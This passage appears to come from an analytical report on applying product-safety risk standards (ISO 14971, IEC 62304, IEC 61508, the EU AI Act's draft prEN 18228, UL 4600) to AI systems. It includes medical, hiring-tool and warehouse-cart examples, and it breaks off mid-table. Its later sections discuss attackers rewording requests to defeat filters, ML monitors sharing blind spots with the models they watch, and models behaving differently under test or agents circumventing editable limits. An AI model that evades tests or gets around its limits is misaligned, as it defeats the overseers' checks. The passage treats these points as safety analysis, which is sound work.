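Suppose the pump gives a dangerous overdose once in 10,000 uses, and one in 100 of these overdoses causes serious harm. (All the figures for the pump are illustrative.) MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that the probability of harm combines the probability of the overdose with the probability that it causes harm, so here it is one in a million per use. If hospitals use the pump ten million times a year, they will see about 1,000 overdoses and ten seriously harmed patients in that time before further controls.

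Whether ten is too many depends on the criteria for acceptable risk, which the manufacturer sets in its risk management plan. Top management must first define a policy for setting these criteria. ISO's official guidance, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted unchanged as *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), lists what the policy should cover: the laws and international standards that apply to the device, the state of the art (what the field currently accepts as good practice), and any worries that patients, doctors or others have raised. If the best comparable pumps seriously harm one patient in ten million uses and the manufacturer adopts that rate as its limit, its own pump's rate is ten times the limit.

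The manufacturer then reduces the risk in a fixed order. It starts with the design, adding a clamp that closes the tube whenever someone takes it out of the pump. This cuts overdoses to one in 50,000 uses, or 200 a year. It then adds a protective measure, a sensor that stops the pump and sounds an alarm if the drug flows too fast, so that only one in 400 of the remaining overdoses causes serious harm. The expected number of serious harms is now one every two years, which is within the limit. Information for users comes last. The manufacturer adds a warning and a training course but leaves them out of its estimate because, unlike the clamp, they depend on nurses remembering them, and it can't tell how many will.

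Controls can create risks of their own. If the new alarm often sounds for no reason, nurses may learn to switch it off. The manufacturer has to check for such effects and judge the overall residual risk, which is the total risk that remains once all the controls are in place. Twenty hazards that each cause one harm every two years would together cause ten harms a year, even though each is within its limit. If a risk is still too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer can weigh it against the medical benefit.

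The manufacturer records all of this in a risk management file, where a reviewer can trace each hazard to a risk estimate, a control, a check that the control works and a decision. In the EU, an outside body assesses the manufacturer of an infusion pump before the pump goes on sale.

After that, the manufacturer has to collect and review information from actual use. If hospitals report five serious overdoses in the first year instead of the expected one every two years, the estimate was probably wrong, and the manufacturer has to reopen the file. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009. With this much information, the original estimates don't have to be very good, provided the manufacturer can correct them before too many people are hurt.

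### When nobody knows how often the software fails

ISO's guidance separates random faults, such as a valve wearing out, from systematic ones, such as a coding error, because systematic faults are harder to quantify. Engineers can measure how often valves wear out, but a coding error is present in every copy of the software from the start and does damage only on particular inputs. The guidance also addresses risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

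The first edition of IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, was published in 2006 and required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of any software failure that could create a hazard. Manufacturers then assigned the software to class A, B or C based on the severity of the possible injury. Class C, for software that could kill or seriously injure someone, has the most demanding rules for design and testing.

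Some manufacturers used the assumed 100 per cent probability of software failure in their general risk estimates, which made every software hazard look certain. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, calls the passage responsible a stumbling block and welcomes its removal in a 2015 amendment. Manufacturers must still assume that the software fails, but only when they decide which class it belongs to.

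The amendment also changed how far controls outside the software can lower its safety class. Previously, hardware controls could lower it by one class, from C to B or from B to A. The *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* from LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, shows the decision tree that replaced this rule. Software starts in class C by default. The manufacturer assumes that it fails, considers the controls outside it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the software can go straight to class A. IEC's *Medical device software* describes this as a "risk-based approach".

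Suppose a coding error could make the pump deliver ten times the right dose, but a mechanical limiter that the software can't override would block the excess. The limiter fails once in a million uses. Even if the software ordered an overdose every time, the limiter would let through only ten a year. If one in 100 overdoses causes harm, that comes to one harmed patient in ten years. The manufacturer doesn't have to estimate how reliable its code is, but it does need a limiter that has a known failure rate and won't fail for the same reason as the software.

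### The European draft, clause by clause

The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, about fifteen months behind schedule. The German public had until 11 November to respond, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, and the text may change before then.

The draft is meant to support Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, to run a risk management system. The European Commission's presentation *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) matches the Act's definition of risk to Guide 51's and contrasts it with definitions like the one in ISO 31000. The draft accordingly excludes "managing risk faced by organizations" from its scope and deals with ISO 31000 in a one-page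 annex. A developer that counts only its own expected losses, as Firm A did with its model for finding software flaws, would not be following this standard.

The order of the clauses is close to that of ISO 14971.

| Clause of the draft | Subject | Nearest clause of ISO 14971 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Management duties, competence, acceptability criteria, plan and file | 4 |
| 5 | How the process fits the AI system's life cycle | None |
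| 6 | Risk analysis, from intended purpose to estimation | 5 |
| 7 | Risk evaluation | 6 |
| 8 | Testing | None |
| 9 | Risk control | 7 |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | 8 |
| 11 | Review of the risk management | 9 |
| 12 | Activities before and after the system goes on the market | 10 |

Clause 4 gives acceptability criteria more prominence than the medical standard does, with separate processes for setting them for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. An annex covers the objective evidence for the criteria. The definitions in *AI Risk Management* describe acceptable risk as what people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The provider sets the criteria, but the definitions recommend consulting the people a system may affect, or organisations that represent them.

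Under Clause 6, the provider starts from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, then considers the system's characteristics, and from these identifies hazards and "risk scenarios". The definition of misuse has a note that misuse can be intentional. This improves on ISO/IEC 23894, whose list of risk sources omits deliberate misuse. Foreseeable misuse also covers interactions with other AI systems.

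The larger change is to the definition of harm, which includes interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination, as well as injury to health. Damage to property or the environment counts only where it can lead to one of those, so the definition is narrower than Guide 51's in that respect.

After evaluating the risks under clause 7, the provider tests the system under clause 8, which covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. Article 9 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. Setting thresholds beforehand stops the provider from choosing a pass mark to fit the results, but the provider can still choose a low one at the start.

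Clause 9 puts controls in the same order as for the pump. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, attributes this order to the standard and finds no priorities in Article 9 itself. That seems too strong, because Article 9 starts with eliminating or reducing risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and reserves protective measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.

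The provider next evaluates the residual risk, first for each hazard and then overall under clause 10. According to VDE, a system whose overall residual risk is unacceptable may not go on the market. Unlike ISO 14971, the draft has no separate clause on weighing a risk against benefits, which matters a good deal when harm includes interference with rights.

Clause 11 requires a review of the whole process. Clause 12 covers collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it, with the AI system's logs as an important source.

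Much of the detail is in informative annexes, which providers don't have to follow to conform to the standard. Annex A gives examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to. Annex C covers the standard's most difficult subject, fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them.

### Whether a standard should set the level

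According to its scope, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The same is true of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, still described the draft as including methods to determine whether a set of measures achieved an acceptable level of risk, but reported that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope in the May draft does not mention such methods.

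There are good reasons to leave the level out. No single figure could suit recruitment, exam marking and border control, which one document has to cover. A figure that was strict when the committee agreed on it could also be lax five years later.

The committee's lack of authority is probably the best reason. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) reports that the European standards writers were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions should stay within the democratic process. It would be odd for a committee made up mostly of company-funded engineers to decide how much discrimination is acceptable in Europe.

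However, a provider can meet the standard while setting a high limit on acceptable risk. If the European Commission cites the finished standard, two providers of similar systems could both be presumed to comply with the Act despite very different levels of risk. In its presentation, the Commission criticised ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 for offering limited requirements, and said that harmonised standards need to be "sufficiently prescriptive". A standard that lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable may not be prescriptive enough.

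ISO 14971 works for medical devices without setting an acceptable level of risk. But device manufacturers also have other standards that set limits for particular devices, comparable products that show what is achievable, and an outside body that reviews their judgement. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool will usually check its own conformity, and it has few comparable products with published results. ISO 14971's success is therefore weak evidence that a standard for AI can also leave the acceptable level of risk unset.

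The argument about authority shows that the committee shouldn't set the level, but another body still could. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could issue guidelines or write "common specifications", its own substitute for a standard. It has written such specifications for medical tests for HIV and the virus that causes COVID-19, setting out how many experiments to run, who should carry them out and what results a test must achieve. Another option is a rule for when to stop reducing risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* applies to the Act the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a provider to keep reducing risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This would leave room for argument, but the provider would have to justify every safeguard it left out.

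### A hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs, and employers use it on 100,000 applicants a year, half of them women. The tool's intended purpose is narrow enough to describe in a paragraph. Foreseeable misuse includes using it for management jobs or letting it reject people a recruiter is supposed to consider.

One hazard is that the tool learned from past decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in their careers. The hazardous situation arises when someone applies who has taken time off to raise children. The harm is discrimination. In tests, the tool shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of equally qualified women. Over a year, that keeps 3,000 women off the shortlist.

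The relative gap is 20 per cent. Pouget and Zuhdi say the Commission might, for example, decide that a consistent 20 per cent disparity in scores between groups should trigger further investigation in job evaluation systems. Under the draft, the provider sets the limit instead. The tool would pass with a limit of 25 per cent and fail with a limit of 10 per cent. Both limits are objective in that anyone can check whether the tool meets them. Anti-discrimination law applies in either case, and a court could find the tool unlawful even if it meets the provider's 25 per cent limit.

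The control steps work reasonably well. The provider can retrain the tool to ignore career gaps, which might cut the relative gap to 5 per cent and the number of women affected to 750. As a protective measure, it can send applications near the cut-off to a recruiter. It can also warn employers not to reject people automatically, although this works only if busy recruiters follow the instructions.

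The method is weaker where it depends on data from actual use. A hospital usually notices when a patient stops breathing, but a rejected applicant rarely learns why they were rejected, and the employer never finds out how well that person would have done the job. Employers may also have no record of which applicants are disabled or belong to an ethnic minority, so they can't calculate the gap for those groups. Identifying "equally qualified" applicants is also difficult, because the provider needs a measure of qualification that doesn't have the same bias as the tool.

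Still, the provider can apply every step of the method. It can describe the purpose, list plausible hazards, run a test that another team could repeat, and find out whether a change reduced the gap. But the method doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

### Putting a score on a right

What counts as an interference with a right determines whether the hiring tool's risk is a probability multiplied by a severity. If the interference is losing a shortlist place she would otherwise have had, each woman in the example has a 6 per cent probability of harm. But one could also say that the tool treats every woman unfairly by judging her with a biased system, whether or not she makes the shortlist. Then the same tool has a 100 per cent probability of harming each woman, and the number harmed is 50,000 instead of 3,000.

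The draft's definition of interference leans towards the broader reading. An interference is an impairment of the protection that a right provides, and it "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". If someone looks at your personal data without your consent, that interferes with your privacy even if you never find out and it has no further consequences. If a system does this to everyone as part of its normal operation, the probability of interference is one, so the assessed risk depends only on severity.

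The draft notes that the definition of severity implies no numerical measure. That is sensible, because people can agree that a wrongful refusal of asylum is worse than a missed job interview without putting a number on either. Medical manufacturers often use a few descriptive levels too. Under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, severity depends on how grave an impact is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. The ETUC newsletter describes a guide, written by Denmark's human rights institute with a European centre for non-profit law, that has organisations deliberate on both severity and likelihood and involve people who may be affected. According to the newsletter, *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that a rights-based approach to AI is feasible. That report, from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), is based on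 interviews with providers, deployers and other experts.

A provider can use a ranking of this kind to decide what to fix first, but it is harder to use it to decide which risks are acceptable. Prinzie, in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, points out that many methods exist for setting acceptable residual risk to health and safety, but that such methods are lacking for fundamental rights. Her example is a system that wrongly rejects a student from an educational programme. Benefits to other people typically can't make up for infringing that student's rights, whereas saving thousands of patients with a pump can justify a small risk to each of them. This may be why the draft has no clause on weighing benefits.

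Law divides rights in a way that a severity scale doesn't capture. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which can lawfully be limited under certain conditions. For a qualified right, the legal question is usually whether an interference has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary, so a serious interference can pass a test that a mild one fails. For an absolute right, the only acceptable level of risk would seem to be zero, which no provider can demonstrate, but setting any higher level looks like permission to violate the right.

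It is therefore safest to use the numbers as evidence about facts. The provider can estimate how many people a system will misjudge, which groups they belong to and how many of the errors someone will correct. A lawyer or a court can use those estimates, but multiplying them by a severity score can't determine whether an interference with a right is lawful. Pouget and Zuhdi note that courts normally decide such questions, and that the answers vary between legal systems in the EU.

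How to check such judgements is also unsettled. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), a companion draft, quotes an earlier version of prEN 18228 that listed ways to verify work on rights risks: consulting people who may be affected or the public bodies that enforce rights, testing in real-world conditions, and review by independent experts. The May 2026 version drops that list from its definition of verification.

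### A general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, so prEN 18228 is not meant to certify them. Its method's limits still matter because many proposals for frontier AI borrow from product safety.

For a general-purpose model, the method fails at the first step, defining the intended purpose. The draft's definition includes "the specific context and conditions of use", as the provider describes them in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The developer of a general-purpose model markets it for writing, coding, medical questions, legal research and whatever else customers think of. It could write a narrower purpose into its terms of use, but people would still use the model in the same ways, and the risk analysis would have to cover the excluded uses as foreseeable misuse.

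When a model has hundreds of millions of users, almost any misuse is foreseeable. The developer can list a thousand hazards and still have no way to tell whether it has missed the most important one. In a later step it checks that its controls are complete, but this confirms only that it has dealt with the hazards it thought of. The developer also can't test the model under all its conditions of use, because there are too many, and good results under one are weak evidence of how it will perform under another. Pouget and Zuhdi compare machine-learning systems to the human body rather than to an engine, whose parts an engineer can check separately.

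Risk estimation has a similar problem. A probability of harm per use is meaningful for the pump because one infusion is much like another. Conversations with a model vary far more. One may concern a birthday poem and the next a flaw in a hospital's software, so an average over all conversations obscures the risk from the few dangerous ones. If the developer considers only those, it has little data, and the probability of harm depends on how many criminals try, how skilled they are and what other tools they have.

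The rule from IEC 62304 looks more promising. The developer could assume that the model will do something dangerous, rather than estimate how often, and rely on controls outside it. In place of the pump's mechanical limiter, which had a known failure rate, the developer might use a filter on requests, checks on customers' identities or staff who watch for abuse. Many filters are themselves machine-learning models, so nobody knows their failure rate either. Attackers also keep rewording a request until something gets through, whereas the pump's limiter only had to handle accidental coding errors. If people can download the model and run it themselves, they can remove the filter.

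The order of controls is also harder to apply. Safe design would mean building a model that lacks the dangerous ability to find security flaws, but the people who repair those flaws use that ability too. Information for users, the last resort for the pump, doesn't stop users who intend harm.

Feedback from use helps with frequent, limited harms. If a model gives bad medical advice, complaints and studies will show it, and the developer can correct the model much as a pump manufacturer would correct a pump. A clean record proves little about the risk of catastrophe. Even if catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of three a year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of a year without one. A developer also cannot plan to learn the true rate by letting the first few happen. By the time it had several years of data, it would have replaced the model many times, and an old model's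 record is a poor guide to the risk from a more capable one.

A developer can still use part of the method if it doesn't try to cover every scenario. It can take one, such as an attack on hospital software, and trace the steps from the model's skill, through what else the attacker needs, to the patients who lose treatment. This shows where a safeguard might stop the attack, even without a reliable estimate of how likely the harm is.

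A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can still define the product's purpose and test the product against it. The provider of the call-centre hiring tool, for example, can test the tool on applications and measure the gap between men and women. The results depend on the model staying the same, so when the developer updates the model, the provider has to run the tests again, which it can do only if it knows about the update.

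## IEC 61508 and the limits of numerical safety targets for machine learning

The infusion pump's mechanical limiter had a known failure rate, so the manufacturer could argue that the pump was safe without knowing how often its software failed. IEC 61508 is the standard for deciding how reliable a protective system that depends on electronics or software must be, and for building it to that level. Engineers use it for emergency shutdown systems, crane load indicators and railway signals, and other standards adapt it for machinery, chemical plants and nuclear power. It sets numerical limits on how often a safety system may fail, and many people would like similar limits for frontier AI. But testing usually cannot show that complex software meets the stricter limits.

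### Safety functions and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) illustrates this with an electric motor. A sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it doesn't respond to an input.

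A safety function is the action the equipment has to perform. Another of IEC's examples is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis might show that the blade has to stop within one second when someone lifts the cover by more than 5 mm. A risk assessment then determines how reliably the blade must stop, based on whether it would bruise a hand or cut it off and how often people lift the cover.

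IEC 61508 expresses the required reliability as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a function has to act no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often or continuously, the level limits its dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns below, which are not part of the standard, show roughly how much failure-free testing it would take to demonstrate each level, using a calculation explained later.

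| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

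The required level depends on how much the safety function has to reduce the risk. IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel with a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. Suppose that without the valve the vessel would burst once in ten years and kill a worker, and that the tolerable limit is one such death in 1,500 years. The valve has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail at most once in 150 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. If the plant also has a separate relief device that works nine times in ten, the valve only has to reduce the risk by a factor of 15, and SIL 1 is enough.

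This division works only if no single cause can disable both the valve and the relief device. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, counts a layer of protection as independent only if someone can demonstrate that it shares no common cause of failure with the others. The tolerable limit has to come from outside the calculation, as it does for medical devices.

### Failures that nobody can measure in advance

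As with the infusion pump, engineers can measure how often parts wear out, but not how often a systematic fault, such as a coding error, will do damage. IEC 61508 also counts mistakes in specifying, maintaining or using the system as systematic faults.

Systematic failures are common. According to IEC, Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 44 per cent of them mainly to a faulty specification. More than 60 per cent of the failures were in the systems before they entered service. IEC also says that SILs were introduced because of the importance of systematic failures.

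For software, however, the standard provides tables of development and testing techniques, with a recommendation for each SIL, and doesn't require a measured failure rate. For example, formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove properties of it, become "highly recommended" at SIL 4. A team that follows the recommendations for SIL 3 can offer its program for a function that is allowed less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours, although nobody has observed the program for nearly that long.

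Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed on what following the practices for a safety integrity level (SIL) shows about the finished system. Good practices remove bugs, so following them is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, which is different from evidence that it fails at a particular low rate.

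A development method's track record doesn't help much either, unless it is very long. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n of its uses, someone who started with no opinion about it should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n+1)/(n+2). A developer that had released eight models without a disaster could therefore claim only a 90 per cent chance that the ninth would be safe, assuming it resembled the others.

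Machine learning fits the tables badly because they are meant for software that people write from a specification, so that a reviewer can trace each part of the code to a requirement. A trained neural network instead consists of numbers that an algorithm adjusted to fit examples. The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, lists artificial intelligence among its software techniques, but only for correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards.

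### The 3/n rule

The alternative is to run the software and count failures. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours with no failures, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would give this result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n.

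A test of 1,000 hours without a failure shows only that the software fails less than about once in 333 hours. To show a rate below 10^-7 per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, the tester needs 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. A thousand identical copies running at once could accumulate those hours in about three and a half years. But a single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, and if someone fixes the bug, the tester has to restart the count because the fix may have introduced a new one.

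The requirements for aircraft are stricter still. A common one is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have a probability of about 10 per cent of at least one such failure over 30 years. Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear.

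They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one real program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion.

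The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two American computer scientists, tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Separate teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Feasible testing can't rule out shared failures either. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably show no shared failure, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

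Software that cannot be fully verified may still be safe. In *Design for Validation*, Britain's aviation regulator admits that it certified the Airbus A320 without being able to fully verify its software. The aircraft went on to have a good safety record. But aircraft makers change their designs slowly and investigators examine every serious accident, whereas a frontier AI developer releases a substantially different model every few months.

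Testing can also be enough for some software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, where those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing works best for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to even the aircraft target would take only about 16 months.

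A language model seems to belong in this group, since a developer can send it millions of requests in a day. But each answer must also be checked for danger, and with 30 million answers, developers will usually need another model to do it. If the grading model misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, running more tests won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point about conventional software in 2011. They argued that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts were now about the test equipment and how the results were judged.

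### When use doesn't match the tests

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. For example, a vision system that passed its tests in summer may fail in snow. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability result from one environment to predict reliability in another.

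Adversaries break the assumption more thoroughly. Suppose a developer sends its model 30 million requests drawn from ordinary traffic and gets no dangerous answers. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is then one in ten million, but only for ordinary traffic. An attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again and post it online, and for that wording the probability of failure may be close to one. A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would break the assumption even if every request were typical.

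### How the standards committees have responded

IEC 61508 mainly addresses systems that fail to do what they should. But a car's camera system can work exactly as designed and still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022, covers such hazards in road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Its users sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink the hazardous groups. For the unknown scenarios they rely largely on exploratory testing, so the same statistical limits apply.

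For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can follow existing functional safety standards. Class II can't fully follow them, but engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough. Engineers have no such methods for Class III, which would probably include frontier models. The document is a Technical Report, so it contains no requirements.

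Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. The committee abandoned a single-document version in May 2024 and is now writing separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the joint working group includes experts from the AI and functional safety committees. The series is still in draft. The record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that comments on the examples closed on 11 April 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the requirements as intended for use with existing functional safety standards, so they won't replace IEC 61508.

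Carmakers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It deals with AI inside production vehicles and describes properties that a maker can use to argue that there is no "unreasonable risk". It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and, on 7 October, registered the first two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Work on a technical report about how to measure the safety of AI in vehicles began only in June, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

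None of these documents is about general-purpose models, and ISO's 2026 guidance on machine learning in medical devices explicitly excludes large language models.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars (third edition, 2023), requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe enough for a particular use. It prescribes no particular technology or development method and sets no pass mark. An independent assessor reviews the safety case, and the developer must keep checking whether its assumptions hold once the product is in service. The standard lists many topics the argument must address, which makes it harder to leave out an awkward one. A safety case can still be persuasive when the product is unsafe, so a lot depends on the assessor.

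### A safety case for a warehouse cart

Suppose a company makes driverless carts that move boxes around a warehouse. Machine-learning software steers each cart using cameras. A separate laser scanner, which involves no machine learning, cuts the motor and applies the brakes if anything is too close. The top claim is that a cart will seriously injure someone at most once in ten million operating hours. The company supports it with the following claims. (The figures are illustrative.)

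| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The analysis covers every important way a cart can seriously hurt someone | Accident records for similar carts and an inspection of the site |
| The software steers a cart at a person at most once in 100 hours | 300 hours of trials in which it never did |
| The scanner and brakes fail at most once in 1,000 such events | 3,000 staged tests without a failure |
| At most one collision in 100 causes a serious injury | A mechanical speed limit, a padded bumper and impact tests |
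| A software fault can't disable the scanner or the brakes | Separate wiring and power, which an inspector can check |

Multiplying the three rates gives one serious injury in ten million hours. A direct test of that claim would have taken 30 million hours, but the company needed only 300 hours of trials, 3,000 staged tests and some impact tests. (Because the case multiplies separate 95 per cent bounds, confidence in the result is nearer 90 per cent, so a careful company would test for longer.)

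An assessor would probably challenge the claim about the scanner. A worker crouching behind a pallet may be hard for both the cameras and the scanner to detect, so the staged tests should focus on situations that fool the cameras. The company can do this because the warehouse is small, the staff aren't trying to get hit, and a cart that has stopped is safe.

### The same argument for a frontier model

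Firm A, whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws, could try to write a similar case. Its top claim might be that public access stays within Firm B's limit, adding no more than a 1 per cent chance per year of an attack that costs outsiders over $1 billion.

The claim to have covered every important hazard is already doubtful for a general-purpose model. Suppose the assessor sets that doubt aside and considers only attacks on hospital software. Firm A argues that its filter will refuse criminals' requests because skilled testers tried to get past it 10,000 times and failed every time. By the 3/n rule, at most three attempts in 10,000 would succeed.

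If criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, that bound allows up to 30 successes a year. To show that they would succeed no more than once in a hundred years on average, the firm would need its testers to make 30 million attempts and fail every time. It might need fewer, because most successes wouldn't lead to a billion-dollar attack, but then it would also need evidence of how many would.

More attempts wouldn't close the larger gap. The firm has evidence that its testers failed to defeat the filter using the methods they knew, but it needs evidence that criminals will fail for a whole year using whatever methods they invent in that time. Nobody can draw a random sample from methods that don't exist yet. The cart's maker also extrapolates, but it has good reason to assume that next year's workers will behave much like this year's.

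A developer can avoid this step if its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. If experts with full access and no filter can't get useful help with an attack, it hardly matters whether criminals get past the filter. This is probably the best safety argument for weaker models, provided the experts brought out the models' full capabilities. Firm A can't use this argument, because people want to buy its model for its skill at finding flaws.

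### Letting limits and monitors carry the claim

Another reply is that the safety claim can rest on limits and monitors around the model, as it rests on the scanner for the cart, so nobody has to prove the model itself safe. TR 5469 and the draft TS 22440 both cover this arrangement, and it works well in some uses. For example, if a company lets an AI agent pay invoices from an account that the bank limits to $10,000 of payments a day, the company can't lose more than that in a day through those payments, however badly the model behaves.

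The probability of failure is also easier to bound than it is for voting programs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* deals with a complex system backed by a second one so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose tests show that the complex system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and assessors put the chance that the simple one has any fault at 1 per cent. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in 100,000. Assessors don't have to show that the two systems fail on different inputs, because a system without faults never fails.

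That requires a rule simple enough to check completely, such as "pay no more than $10,000 a day". Checking "don't help anyone attack a hospital" requires judging what a text means and how someone will use it. In practice that means using another machine-learning model as the monitor, which brings back the problem of shared failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task in 1,000. If its monitor fails independently and misses one dangerous action in 1,000, one task in a million goes wrong unnoticed. If the monitor has similar blind spots and misses half of the dangerous actions, one task in 2,000 goes wrong unnoticed.

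When a monitor detects a problem, it also needs a way to put the system into a safe condition, which functional safety engineers call the safe state. Rausand notes that some equipment is safe only as long as something keeps controlling it. The cart can stop and the agent can pause, but an answer that describes a software flaw can't be recalled once a criminal has read it, and switching off a model that defends a hospital's network may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

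The limit must also be out of the model's reach. Unlike steam behind a valve, an agent trained to complete tasks may look for a way around whatever stops it. A payment limit set at the bank is much harder to get around than one in a settings file that the agent can edit. All of this favours safety cases for particular uses over a safety case for the model itself, because the bank's limit doesn't restrict the same model when another customer uses it.

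## ISO/IEC 42001 and what a management system certificate proves

The bank's payment limit protects a company only if someone sets it correctly, checks that nobody has raised it and finds out when an agent gets around it. ISO/IEC 42001 covers this organisational side of managing AI. It contains requirements, so certifiers can audit companies against it, and several frontier developers advertise their certificates. Like the kettle factory's ISO 9001 certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is only indirect evidence about the product.

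### The clauses and the cycle behind them

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces unchanged. These clauses share their numbers, titles and much of their wording with those of ISO 9001 and ISO's other management system standards, so a firm can manage quality, security and AI through one set of meetings and internal audits. Their order roughly follows the plan-do-check-act cycle from quality engineering, in which an organisation plans its work, carries it out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The stages in the table are customary and are not part of the standard's text.

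| Clause | Stage | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Plan | Identify the issues and interested parties that matter, and set the scope |
| 5 Leadership | Plan | Issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
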